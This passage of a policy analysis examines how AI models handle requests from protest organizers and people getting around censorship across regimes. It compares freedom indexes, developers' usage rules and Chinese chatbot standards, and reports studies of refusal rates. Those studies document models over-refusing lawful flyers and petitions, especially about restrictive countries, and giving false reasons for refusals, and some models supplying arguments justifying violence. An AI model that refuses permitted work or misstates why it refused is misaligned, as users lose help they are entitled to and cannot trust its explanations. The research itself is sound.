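Internet freedom ratings can lag events by more than a year. Police in Kenya fired on protesters in June 2024. TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* reports that Kenya had the year's largest fall in internet freedom, but Freedom House didn't publish that rating until November 2025, nearly 17 months after the shootings.

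Georgia is a similar case. Large protests began there in 2024, and the police treated demonstrators brutally throughout 2025. Freedom House lowered Georgia's internet score by four points in its 2025 edition but still rated the country Free. It changed the rating to Partly Free only in the 2026 edition, which came out in October. Until then, a model that relied on the label would have treated an organizer in Tbilisi as if they were in the permissive capital.

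Different indexes can also point in opposite directions.

| Country | Freedom House | V-Dem, for 2025 | What one label would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free, 81 out of 100 | An electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one | Federal surveillance of online activists in Minnesota |
| India | Partly Free, 62 out of 100 | Electoral autocracy | Platforms must remove posts within three hours if the authorities flag them |
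| Bangladesh | Largest gain in internet freedom two years running | Closed autocracy | The danger depends on which party someone supports |
| Nigeria | A significant fall in internet freedom | Upgraded to electoral democracy | Months of internet disruption in parts of Zamfara State |

The two indexes seem to disagree about Bangladesh because they measure different things. An unelected interim government ran the country from the uprising of August 2024 until the election of February 2026, which probably explains V-Dem's rating. That government went a year without shutting down the internet, which counts in its favor on an index of internet freedom. Neither rating would help an organizer much, because a march by supporters of the ousted Awami League would have been much more dangerous than a march by the students who had overthrown it. Vesteinsson reports that the interim government banned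 the party from the election and that more than 280 journalists faced politicized charges, mostly over coverage that seemed too favorable to the party.

The danger in Nigeria varies by region. Democracy Without Borders lists the country among those that V-Dem upgraded, but the upgrade didn't help people in Zamfara who couldn't get online.

Backsliding democracies are the hardest cases for a rule based on country ratings, because a country can stay in one category for years and then suddenly change. The United States scored 73 for internet freedom in 2026, three points above the lowest score that counts as Free. If a model gave full help only for countries rated Free, a slightly worse year could end that help for everyone in the United States. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years whenever it improves its data, so a country's category can change even when conditions there have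 not. Limiting full help to countries rated Free would also be very restrictive. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, note that the countries rated Free in *Freedom on the Net* have only 9.1% of all internet users. The index now covers only 38 countries, after Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 others, so a model would have no current rating for most countries.

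The Oversight Board used ratings more carefully when it chose countries for its tests. It used Freedom House's scores specifically for free expression, along with evidence that governments enforced laws against criticizing them. A developer would do well to copy this approach, because an organizer needs to know whether the police arrest people over flyers, and an average of 25 answers can't show that.

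### Working out where the user is

Accurate information about a country doesn't help if the model applies it to a user in a different country. A developer can guess a user's location from the IP address, the billing details or the phone number on the account. The conversation may also contain clues, such as the language, the currency or a street name. Any of these can mislead, since a Russian speaker may live in Berlin and someone who pays with a British bank card may be visiting Bangkok.

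Locations inferred from internet addresses are more likely to be wrong for people in restrictive countries, who have the most reason to use a VPN. An organizer in Iran may appear to be in the Netherlands. A model that warned only users with addresses in restrictive countries would miss many of the people who most needed the warning. A developer could check for signs of a VPN, as many mainstream Russian services now do, but should use the result only to treat the apparent location as unreliable, because keeping a list of VPN users could endanger them.

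More than one country may also matter. The law where the march takes place determines what could happen to the marchers. Police where the user lives can seize their phone, and a government abroad may be able to punish relatives who still live there. The Oversight Board imagines demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Australian law governs their march, but some of them may have relatives in the country they are protesting about.

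Often the simplest way to learn which country a user is in is to ask. The organizer of the march on the health ministry has to name the city anyway to get a route from the station. The model can write a flyer without knowing the city, so in that case it can explain that the legal risk depends on the country and let the user decide whether to say more. It should not insist on an answer, because the answer becomes part of a stored conversation.

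Some users will lie about where they live if the answer affects what they get, just as children in Australia have got around age checks to use social media. In one study that Vesteinsson cites, over 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds there were still using social media after the ban on accounts for under-16s, and 57% of those said they had manipulated the age checks. An organizer in the restrictive capital could say they were in Stockholm. Because of a rule meant to protect them, they would then get the plan without any warning about prison. A violent user could falsely claim to live under a dictatorship to get advice on hiding from the police.

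Demanding proof would be worse. In Turkey, people often go to prison for criticizing the president online. A bill there would make social media users confirm their age through a government identity system, which would connect every account to a real name. A chatbot that required identity papers before discussing a protest would create a similar record.

### Four policies for the same march

The organizer still wants a flyer, a route and a plan for twenty marshals. A developer could choose among four general policies.

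| Policy | Permissive capital | Restrictive capital | If the model mistakes one for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everywhere | No help with a lawful march | No help, and perhaps worse advice from elsewhere | No difference |
| Help everywhere in the same way | The full plan | The full plan, with nothing about prison | No difference |
| Vary the help by regime | The full plan | A refusal or general information | A lawful march gets no plan, or an organizer in danger gets one without a warning |
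| Keep the help constant and vary the warnings | The full plan and a reminder to notify the police | The same plan, with the penalties and ways to reduce the danger | An unnecessary paragraph, or a missing warning |

Refusing everywhere means nobody goes to prison over a plan the model wrote. The developer doesn't have to judge any government, and the policy works without the user's location. It would be the right policy if violent users were common, or if a few could do enormous damage with a route and a flyer, but neither is likely for an ordinary march. In the permissive capital, the policy gives up nearly all the benefit of helping, only to avoid the risk of a small fine. It also favors governments, which have staff to plan their own rallies.

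Giving everyone identical help is equally simple, and it treats people's rights as the same wherever they live. Users also gain nothing by lying about their location. The policy fails in the restrictive capital because it withholds a warning the organizer needs. Inviting people to message the organizer's personal number is good practice on a flyer elsewhere, but there it helps the police identify the organizer, and a human adviser who knew that and said nothing would be negligent.

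Varying help by regime is the most attractive policy in theory, because r and D differ between countries. With accurate information, a model could help wherever the benefit outweighed the danger and refuse wherever it didn't. Some dangers are also hard to convey in a warning, since a person who has never seen police fire into a crowd may not take the possibility seriously. In practice, the policy is vulnerable to every problem with ratings and locations. Even when it works as intended, it gives the least help to people with the fewest alternatives and, like a direct judgment of consequences, rewards governments for harsher penalties.

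Some people would do the opposite and have models help users more under repressive governments. This makes sense for a few requests, since an investigation into a peaceful march doesn't deserve the same cooperation as an investigation into a stabbing. As a general rule, though, it would let anyone get more dangerous help by claiming to live under a dictator.

The fourth policy keeps the help constant and changes the warnings, and it works best when the organizer's location is uncertain. If the model wrongly places the organizer in the restrictive capital, the organizer reads a paragraph they didn't need. The opposite mistake is more serious, so the model should include a short warning whenever the location is unclear. Users have little reason to lie about where they are, because every location leads to the same plan. In the formula, the warning lowers r without reducing the benefit.

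Warnings can do harm too. If every political answer comes with one, people will stop reading them, and a frightening description of the penalties can discourage a lawful march almost as effectively as a refusal. A warning can also be wrong. In the backsliding capital, nobody knows what a marshal risks until a court rules. The model doesn't need to decide whether the country is still a democracy. It should describe the new public order rule and the two pending prosecutions, say that the outcome is uncertain, and suggest asking a local lawyer.

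The model should also adapt what it writes to the local danger, even when it gives the same level of help everywhere. In the restrictive capital, a good marshal plan would identify people by position instead of name, and the flyer would leave out personal phone numbers. The organizer still gets everything they asked for. If the organizer wants the names included after hearing the risk, the model should ask whether the marshals have agreed, because they are the ones the police would find.

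The policy is hardest to defend when police are already shooting at crowds, as in Tanzania. A warning doesn't protect marchers from gunfire, and some of the 400 may come only because the flyer was persuasive. The model should tell the organizer plainly that the march could get people killed and offer to help with something less exposed, such as a petition or a day when supporters stay at home. It should help plan the march only if the organizer still wants it and the flyer includes a warning about the danger. A developer could reasonably go further and have the model decline to advertise any gathering in a city where police have fired on protesters that week. The model would need current news to apply that rule, and it should lift the restriction when the shooting stops.

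## What AI developers' published rules say

No large AI developer has published a rule that clearly adopts one of these four policies. To work out whether a model should help with a banned march, a reader has to combine general rules about law, harm, privacy and politics, which sometimes conflict.

AI developers put their rules for customers in usage policies and their rules for the model itself in a model spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long ones, and Microsoft followed in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

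OpenAI updated its Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and published a larger rewrite on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, OpenAI's limits on every use of its models, did not change. The October 2025 version is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's position, though some of the wording has changed.

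Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its usage policy dates from September 2025, and a newer version takes effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by the tracker ConductAtlas.

### Protest and political activity

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lets its models write persuasive political content for a broad audience but not content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or demographic groups. For example, the models may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain by playing on their money worries.

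OpenAI's rules permit a flyer calling the whole city to march on the health ministry. A model following them might refuse to write a second flyer for young nurses who fear losing their jobs, although trade unions write such flyers all the time. It is hard to tell how narrow an audience must be before a request is forbidden, because one of OpenAI's forbidden examples is a question about turning "Indian voters", a group of more than 900 million people, against their government.

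OpenAI's usage policies go further and prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. That would probably cover the thousands of identical texts that Kenyan protesters sent to lawmakers. Whether it covers a march to demand a minister's resignation depends on what counts as lobbying, which the Model Spec doesn't define. The model could therefore comply with the Model Spec by writing a flyer for the march, and OpenAI could still have grounds to close the user's account under its usage policies.

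Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* explains that in 2025 the company narrowed its ban on political content to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. The narrower ban clearly allows help with organizing an honest march. It would prohibit help with blockading a polling station, but probably not with blockading the road outside a health ministry, because that disrupts traffic rather than a democratic process.

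Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has no rule about demonstrations. It gives Claude an unranked list of values to weigh, including political freedom, personal autonomy, the rule of law and legitimate authority. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million intends harm, while others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because little harm is possible or the benefits are large. This reasoning favors helping someone plan a protest route and marshals.

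Two of OpenAI's later changes could affect an organizer. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should not take part in "dangerous activities". A 16-year-old's plan for a march in the restrictive capital might count as one, although OpenAI lists the phrase beside self-harm and substance misuse and probably had other dangers in mind. The October 2026 rewrite lets users override the rule that agents should limit the side effects of their actions, as Mowshowitz notes. An organizer could therefore tell an agent to file the police notice without checking first, which is convenient in the permissive capital but risky in the restrictive one.

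### Privacy tools and circumvention

OpenAI's rules on law, illicit behavior and privacy don't mention VPNs, Tor or censorship. In the nearest example, which concerns copyright, the model should decline to help a user get past a news site's paywall. Extending that example to a government's block would be a mistake, because the block cuts the publisher off from its readers rather than protecting it as a paywall does.

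The general rules favor the student who wants to open the foreign news site. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions, to refuse only when a rule requires it, and not to avoid topics in ways that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, adds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. That principle covers discussing censorship but not supplying the settings for a VPN.

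OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behavior is the obstacle to helping with these requests. Once a user indicates illicit intent, the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model may tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods but may not give tips to someone who wants to get away with shoplifting.

Suppose a student in Iran writes that VPNs are illegal there and asks how to install one. On one reading of the rule, the student has announced illicit intent and would be refused, while a second student who leaves out the law would get the instructions. The first student would then be refused for mentioning the fact the model needed to give a useful warning. The same thing could happen to an organizer who mentions that the police have banned the march.

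Anthropic doesn't address circumvention by private users either. The constitution's list of values includes access to information and freedom from undue surveillance, both of which support answering the student. The usage policy bans customers from identifying content for a government to censor, but it doesn't cover readers who want to see that content.

### Surveillance

Both companies are much clearer about people who conduct surveillance. Under OpenAI's red lines, its models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance" in any deployment. Its usage policies that took effect in October 2025 also prohibit building facial recognition databases without people's consent and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Building a database of faces from photographs of the march would break these rules, but explaining to the marchers how to keep their faces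 out of it would not.

OpenAI's privacy rule protects officials too. The model may give a mayor's office telephone number but not a personal one, even if the personal number is already online. If the Finance Bill GPT gave out lawmakers' personal numbers, today's rule would forbid that.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to report anyone on their own initiative, but the company monitors conversations automatically. After a human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm "or other severe public safety risks". The threat criterion wouldn't cover a peaceful organizer, but "public safety risks" is vaguer, and the government of the restrictive capital would call the march one.

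Anthropic's usage policy prohibits tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and it specifically mentions facial recognition and predictive policing. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to monitor people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, or to compile profiles based on sensitive characteristics. These bans also apply to activists. A marcher who asks an agent to identify a violent police officer from a photograph would break the same rule as a police force that asks it to identify marchers. The rule is easier to apply without an exception for the marcher's request, though one can argue that the request deserves different treatment because the officer was exercising public power.

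The constitution also gives a reason to refuse that goes beyond customer rules. Anthropic observes that people who seize or keep power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, like a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

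Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. An exception published in 2024 let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, while keeping the bans on censorship and domestic surveillance. The ban on domestic surveillance does little for protesters when the agency studying them belongs to another country. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't cover every model, since the company has some for specialized uses that don't fully fit it.

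### Whose law counts

In its first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI told the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that the law doesn't require this, at least in the United States. Taken literally, the rule would have stopped the model from helping with any banned march. The February 2025 revision, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* analyzes, limited the rule to illegal acts by the assistant itself. By October 2025, the Spec required the model to operate "within applicable legal constraints".

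Even after that change, whether OpenAI's models may help the organizer depends on what "illicit" means, because OpenAI kept its separate rule against facilitating illicit behavior and placed it among its hard rules, which it calls the root level. The change alone seems to allow the help, since an American company rarely breaks a law that applies to it by writing a flyer for a march abroad.

OpenAI doesn't define the word. If it means illegal where the user is, the model must refuse to help with the march in the restrictive capital, but if it means seriously wrong or harmful, the model can help. The narrower second meaning seems better, because OpenAI's main examples under the rule are a bomb and a shooting, and it elsewhere tells the model not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. However, OpenAI also says that the model should do nothing when two root-level principles conflict, so a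 model that isn't sure which principle applies could easily end up refusing.

Under the same rule, OpenAI says the model should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. The model can still ask where a march should end, because it needs to know that to plan a route, but it couldn't ask an organizer why they want to avoid a police line. This protects people from interrogation but also removes one of the better ways to tell a frightened crowd from a dangerous one.

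OpenAI says the country whose law applies can vary with the situation. Its examples are the places where the user and the business building on the model are based, and they don't include the country the request is about. A user in Brisbane who asks for a flyer about the Thai king should therefore get it, although the examples may not be a complete list.

The case of the user in Bangkok is harder. Thai law could clearly apply there, but OpenAI makes compliance with local law subject to its red lines, which state that human rights are paramount. In them, OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". That promise restricts what customers do with a model. The red lines don't specify whether OpenAI would itself erode participation by having ChatGPT refuse to help with every flyer the Thai police dislike.

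Anthropic has no comparable rule about local law. Its constitution says Claude should act like a conscientious professional, which includes paying attention to relevant laws. It also says that laws may fail to prevent abuses of power, or may change in ways that make such abuses easier, and that Claude's support for checks and balances should not depend on the law requiring it. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether the people who hold it gained it by a fair process, can be held to account, and act openly.

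The restrictive capital does badly on the second test because its courts uphold every ban. But Anthropic wrote the tests to help Claude decide when to refuse the powerful. They could easily be extended to decide when a user may disobey the powerful, but the constitution doesn't explicitly do this. Even if it did, the tests wouldn't settle much in the backsliding capital, where nobody can predict how the courts will rule.

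Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document emphasizes rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. If someone asks for help with a banned march, OpenAI's model therefore has to classify the request, while Claude has to weigh it. Classification should be more predictable, which helps an organizer who needs to know in advance whether the model will assist, but it loses this advantage when the rule doesn't define the word that decides the case.

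Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. A peaceful march that the police have banned would be a good example to add, because OpenAI would have to decide what it means by "illicit". For now, OpenAI leaves cases like this to the model. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

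### Telling the user that the law changed the answer

OpenAI has the most specific rule on disclosure. The model must flag in each affected response what it left out because of local law, and it must also identify anything it adds for legal reasons.

The rule has three gaps. It applies to omissions "above and beyond" the Model Spec's own limits, so a model that treats the banned march as illicit can refuse without mentioning the local law. The wider commitment to transparency also binds only OpenAI's own consumer products, though the company encourages businesses that build on its models to follow it. OpenAI says users can always turn to ChatGPT, but it doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or Iran. Finally, the rule covers only legal requirements, so it may not require OpenAI to disclose a change it makes to its training at an official's informal request.

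In October 2025, OpenAI said that localization would never override its binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". In February 2026, it repeated the promise without that exception and added that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. The only pilot named in the later statement is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum. The promise is easy to keep in Estonia, but a government that punishes criticism of its ruler would want the exception for legal compliance.

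Anthropic's rules require less explanation but cover more situations. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if a business customer instructs otherwise, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It need not say why. It also shouldn't give a weakened answer while pretending to do its best. Together these amount to a rule against deflection, whether the reason for not helping is a law, a customer's instruction or Claude's own judgment. But a user in Bangkok who gets a refusal without a reason can't tell whether it is due to section 112, which would be grounds to worry about the police, or to a decision by Anthropic or the company running the app.

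### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The other large developers mostly just tell users to obey the law. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bars any use that violates applicable law. It also bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A peaceful march could qualify under the public benefit exception, but the organizer can't know that before asking.

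Until February 2025, Google's broader AI principles included a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. The revised principles still commit the company to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which would support helping the organizer. They don't cover cases where those principles conflict with local law.

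Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models forbids using them to plan or further unlawful activity, and the license requires compliance with applicable laws. Under a literal reading, an organizer who uses Llama on a laptop to plan a march breaks the policy if the march is illegal in that capital. Meta would probably never know. It probably wouldn't know about police use either, as the Llama-based monitoring tool that OpenAI discovered suggests.

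xAI's acceptable use policy tells customers to comply with the law and not to harm people, and otherwise leaves them free. The instructions for Grok that xAI published in 2025 told the model not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". This has the same difficulty as OpenAI's "illicit". "Clearly" would help an organizer who doesn't mention the ban.

DeepSeek's rules differ between its app and its downloadable R1 model. The app's terms place disputes under the law of mainland China. The company released R1's weights in January 2025 under the MIT license, a software license with no rules about use. A person who downloads R1 therefore has no usage policy to obey, but the model still has whatever restrictions DeepSeek trained into it.

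None of these documents has a specific rule for protest organizing or censorship circumvention. The table shows how their wording applies to an adult who openly mentions the local law.

| Developer | March in the permissive capital | Banned march in the restrictive capital | VPN where the law forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help, unless the flyer targets a demographic group | Depends on the meaning of "illicit" | Same |
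| Anthropic | Help | Left to Claude's judgment; the legitimacy tests favor helping | Left to Claude's judgment; access to information favors helping |
| Google | Help | Barred as illegal, unless Google sees a public benefit | Same |
| Meta (Llama) | Help | Barred on paper, but Meta can't enforce it on a private computer | Same |
| xAI | Help | Depends on what is "clearly" criminal | Same |
| DeepSeek's app in China | Chinese rules on political content apply | Refuse | Refuse |

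### What China requires of chatbots

China is the clearest case of a government writing the refusal policy itself. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require upholding "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. An official could apply the last of these prohibitions to a flyer demanding a minister's resignation. The list would fail the first part of the three-part test because it is too vague to show what is forbidden.

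The Measures also require any service with the capacity for "social mobilization" or for shaping public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or suspending the service, and then keep records and report to the authorities. An organizer whose request is treated as illegal activity therefore risks being reported as well as refused.

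A February 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests. Providers need a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A second set of at least 500 questions that the model should answer measures over-refusal, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. This set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. China turned much of this scheme into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

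The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was also testing models itself, requiring companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to submit them for questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping. The threshold for Chinese developers is numerical, so inspectors can measure compliance. The Measures call for transparency in general terms but don't require that users be told when a rule has changed a model's answer.

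### What other governments have asked for

Pressure elsewhere has been less systematic. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. On March 1 the government advised platforms to get its permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models in India, but it dropped the advice about permission two weeks later. Google said Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics and that the company was working to improve it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any later change was due to the minister rather than ordinary corrections.

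In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The order covered existing posts on X, so it worked like an order to block any other social media posts. If Grok had produced the insults in a private chat, the court could only have blocked the whole service. That may be one reason governments seek changes to the model itself, as in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was discussing for the Emirati government.

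In the sharpest known dispute, the U.S. Defense Department demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued.

The demand was to apply the local-law standard to surveillance. The argument for it is that elected lawmakers, not a company, should decide what the military may do. One objection is that the law may allow more than voters realize. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn such data into a list of everyone who attended a march. A company that accepts "any lawful purpose" has to help make such lists until a court or Congress forbids it.

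## How models respond when tested

Developers' published rules leave much of the organizer's request to the model's judgment, so the practical way to learn how a model will respond is to test it. Two studies from 2026 tested requests most like the one about the march on the health ministry. The Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers criticizing leaders and governments, and Liu and colleagues asked for help with lawful petitions, strikes and demonstrations. Both found that many models refuse more often when the request concerns a repressive government, although the difference in refusal rates varies greatly between models.

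### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

In March 2026 the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for critical material: a flyer for a protest in the country concerned, and a limerick mocking the target. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that justified or joked about violence. The targets in each place were a named leader, the leader's office, a ruling institution and the government in general. The Board repeated every request five times and, after losing some responses to technical failures, had 13,524.

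Five of the jurisdictions were permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and five were restrictive (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The Board sent all its prompts in English from an Australian internet address, through the interfaces that businesses use to build on the models. It switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore apply to the underlying models, and a consumer chatbot built on one might refuse more or less.

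On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
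| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

After allowing for differences between models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, probably because the sample included only ten jurisdictions, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the study, and its Llama model did not do especially well.

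GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries almost identically, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests even where criticism is legal and safe. An even refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has a good policy.

Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which suggests that the prospect of a protest mattered as well as the criticism. But the flyer refusals are hard to interpret, because the request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and the model probably couldn't see the Australian address. A model that refused the flyer about Thailand may have been extending Thai restrictions to a user in Brisbane, or it may have inferred that the user was in Bangkok. The limerick request doesn't have this problem, but the Board's headline figures combine the results for both requests.

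Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both countries with restrictive laws and countries with permissive ones. When they answered, they were more likely to say that the user should support permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Concern about danger partly explains the second result. Of 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers for permissive countries. A few models account for most of the difference. Whenever either DeepSeek model gave an answer about a Chinese target, it advised against protesting.

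All the models except Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence, whichever country was the target. Those two refused only 72% and 73%. They never refused a flyer or a limerick, so the models that helped the organizer most also gave the most help to someone who wanted to justify attacking the minister. When the Board asked for an argument that violence against the authorities was justified, Gemini 3 Flash supplied one 46% of the time.

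### Which leaders the models protected

The Board also reported how often three of the models refused to make a flyer criticizing a named leader. Each model had five attempts.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
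| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not stated | 5 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers about Erdoğan, even though Turkey actively prosecutes people who insult its president. If the models were applying laws against criticism, they should refuse to write flyers about Erdoğan about as often as flyers about Xi.

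Taiwan is an exception in the other direction. It has strong protections for free speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about at least one restrictive jurisdiction. Anthropic's models were the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. (The Board's table on Taiwan also covers the other companies, but its rows for Google and DeepSeek contradict the text and appear to be swapped.)

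The Board doesn't explain the Taiwan result. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive. If so, restrictive laws would predict refusals well on average, even though the models weren't responding to the laws themselves.

### Reasons that don't hold up

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every flyer about Trump and King Charles but refused one about Erdoğan, saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". DeepSeek-V3 refused a flyer about the Saudi government, citing Saudi law, the safety of anyone associated with the flyer, and norms against interfering in sovereign states. Llama 4 Maverick often said only that it couldn't help.

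The Board's caution about stated reasons applies to all of these. A model generates its reason as plausible text, like the rest of its answer, and may have no access to what caused the refusal.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues regularly ask models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages on social and political topics (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, giving the page's "extraordinary length" as one reason, although it had repeated more than 380 longer pages.

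A false reason for a refusal can mislead users. An organizer who believes that a model never criticizes politicians may give up, even though the same request might succeed on another try. Someone told that a flyer is illegal may wrongly conclude that local law forbids it.

### Why a censor might fear a petition more than an insult

Liu and colleagues started from a theory about why Chinese censors target organizing more than criticism, a pattern that political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts documented in a 2013 study.

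The theory explains this by how each kind of speech affects the government. Rulers who don't face competitive elections can use criticism to learn which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing, and then deal with grievances before they grow.

Organizing is more dangerous to repressive governments than criticism is. Joining a protest is risky when few people turn up and safer when thousands do, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to see. People under a repressive government hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many neighbors would join. A public call to meet at the station on Saturday can change those expectations even if it contains no criticism.

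A model that has absorbed a government's priorities should therefore resist helping people organize even when they support the government, since people who learn to gather for one purpose can gather for another. It should also resist mainly when the organizing involves that government's own population, because a strike in Marseille doesn't threaten the authorities in Beijing. Mere caution about politics wouldn't particularly lead a model to show either pattern.

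### The same request in Chengdu and Paris

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests, as if from an ordinary citizen, on 18 topics such as pensions and voter identification. They used minimal pairs, which are requests identical except for one feature. In the pension reform set, the cities were Chengdu and Xi'an in one version, Paris and Toulouse in another, and the invented Ashford and Northgate in a third. Only the place names and the government's name changed.

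Half of the requests asked for help organizing others in a peaceful, lawful protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The other half were the same length but asked for work that one person could do alone, such as an opinion article. Within each half, some users supported the government's policy and others opposed it.

The researchers compared four models developed in China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four developed in the United States (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They also tested two small open models, one from each country.

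| Share of English requests refused | Chinese-developed models | US-developed models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi supplied a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user toward officially approved channels.

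The effect of organizing also matches the theory. Among the Chinese-developed models, organizing raised the refusal rate from 41.7% to 65.7% when the user opposed the government and from 23.6% to 53.7% when the user supported it. These models therefore refused to help organize support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticize it.

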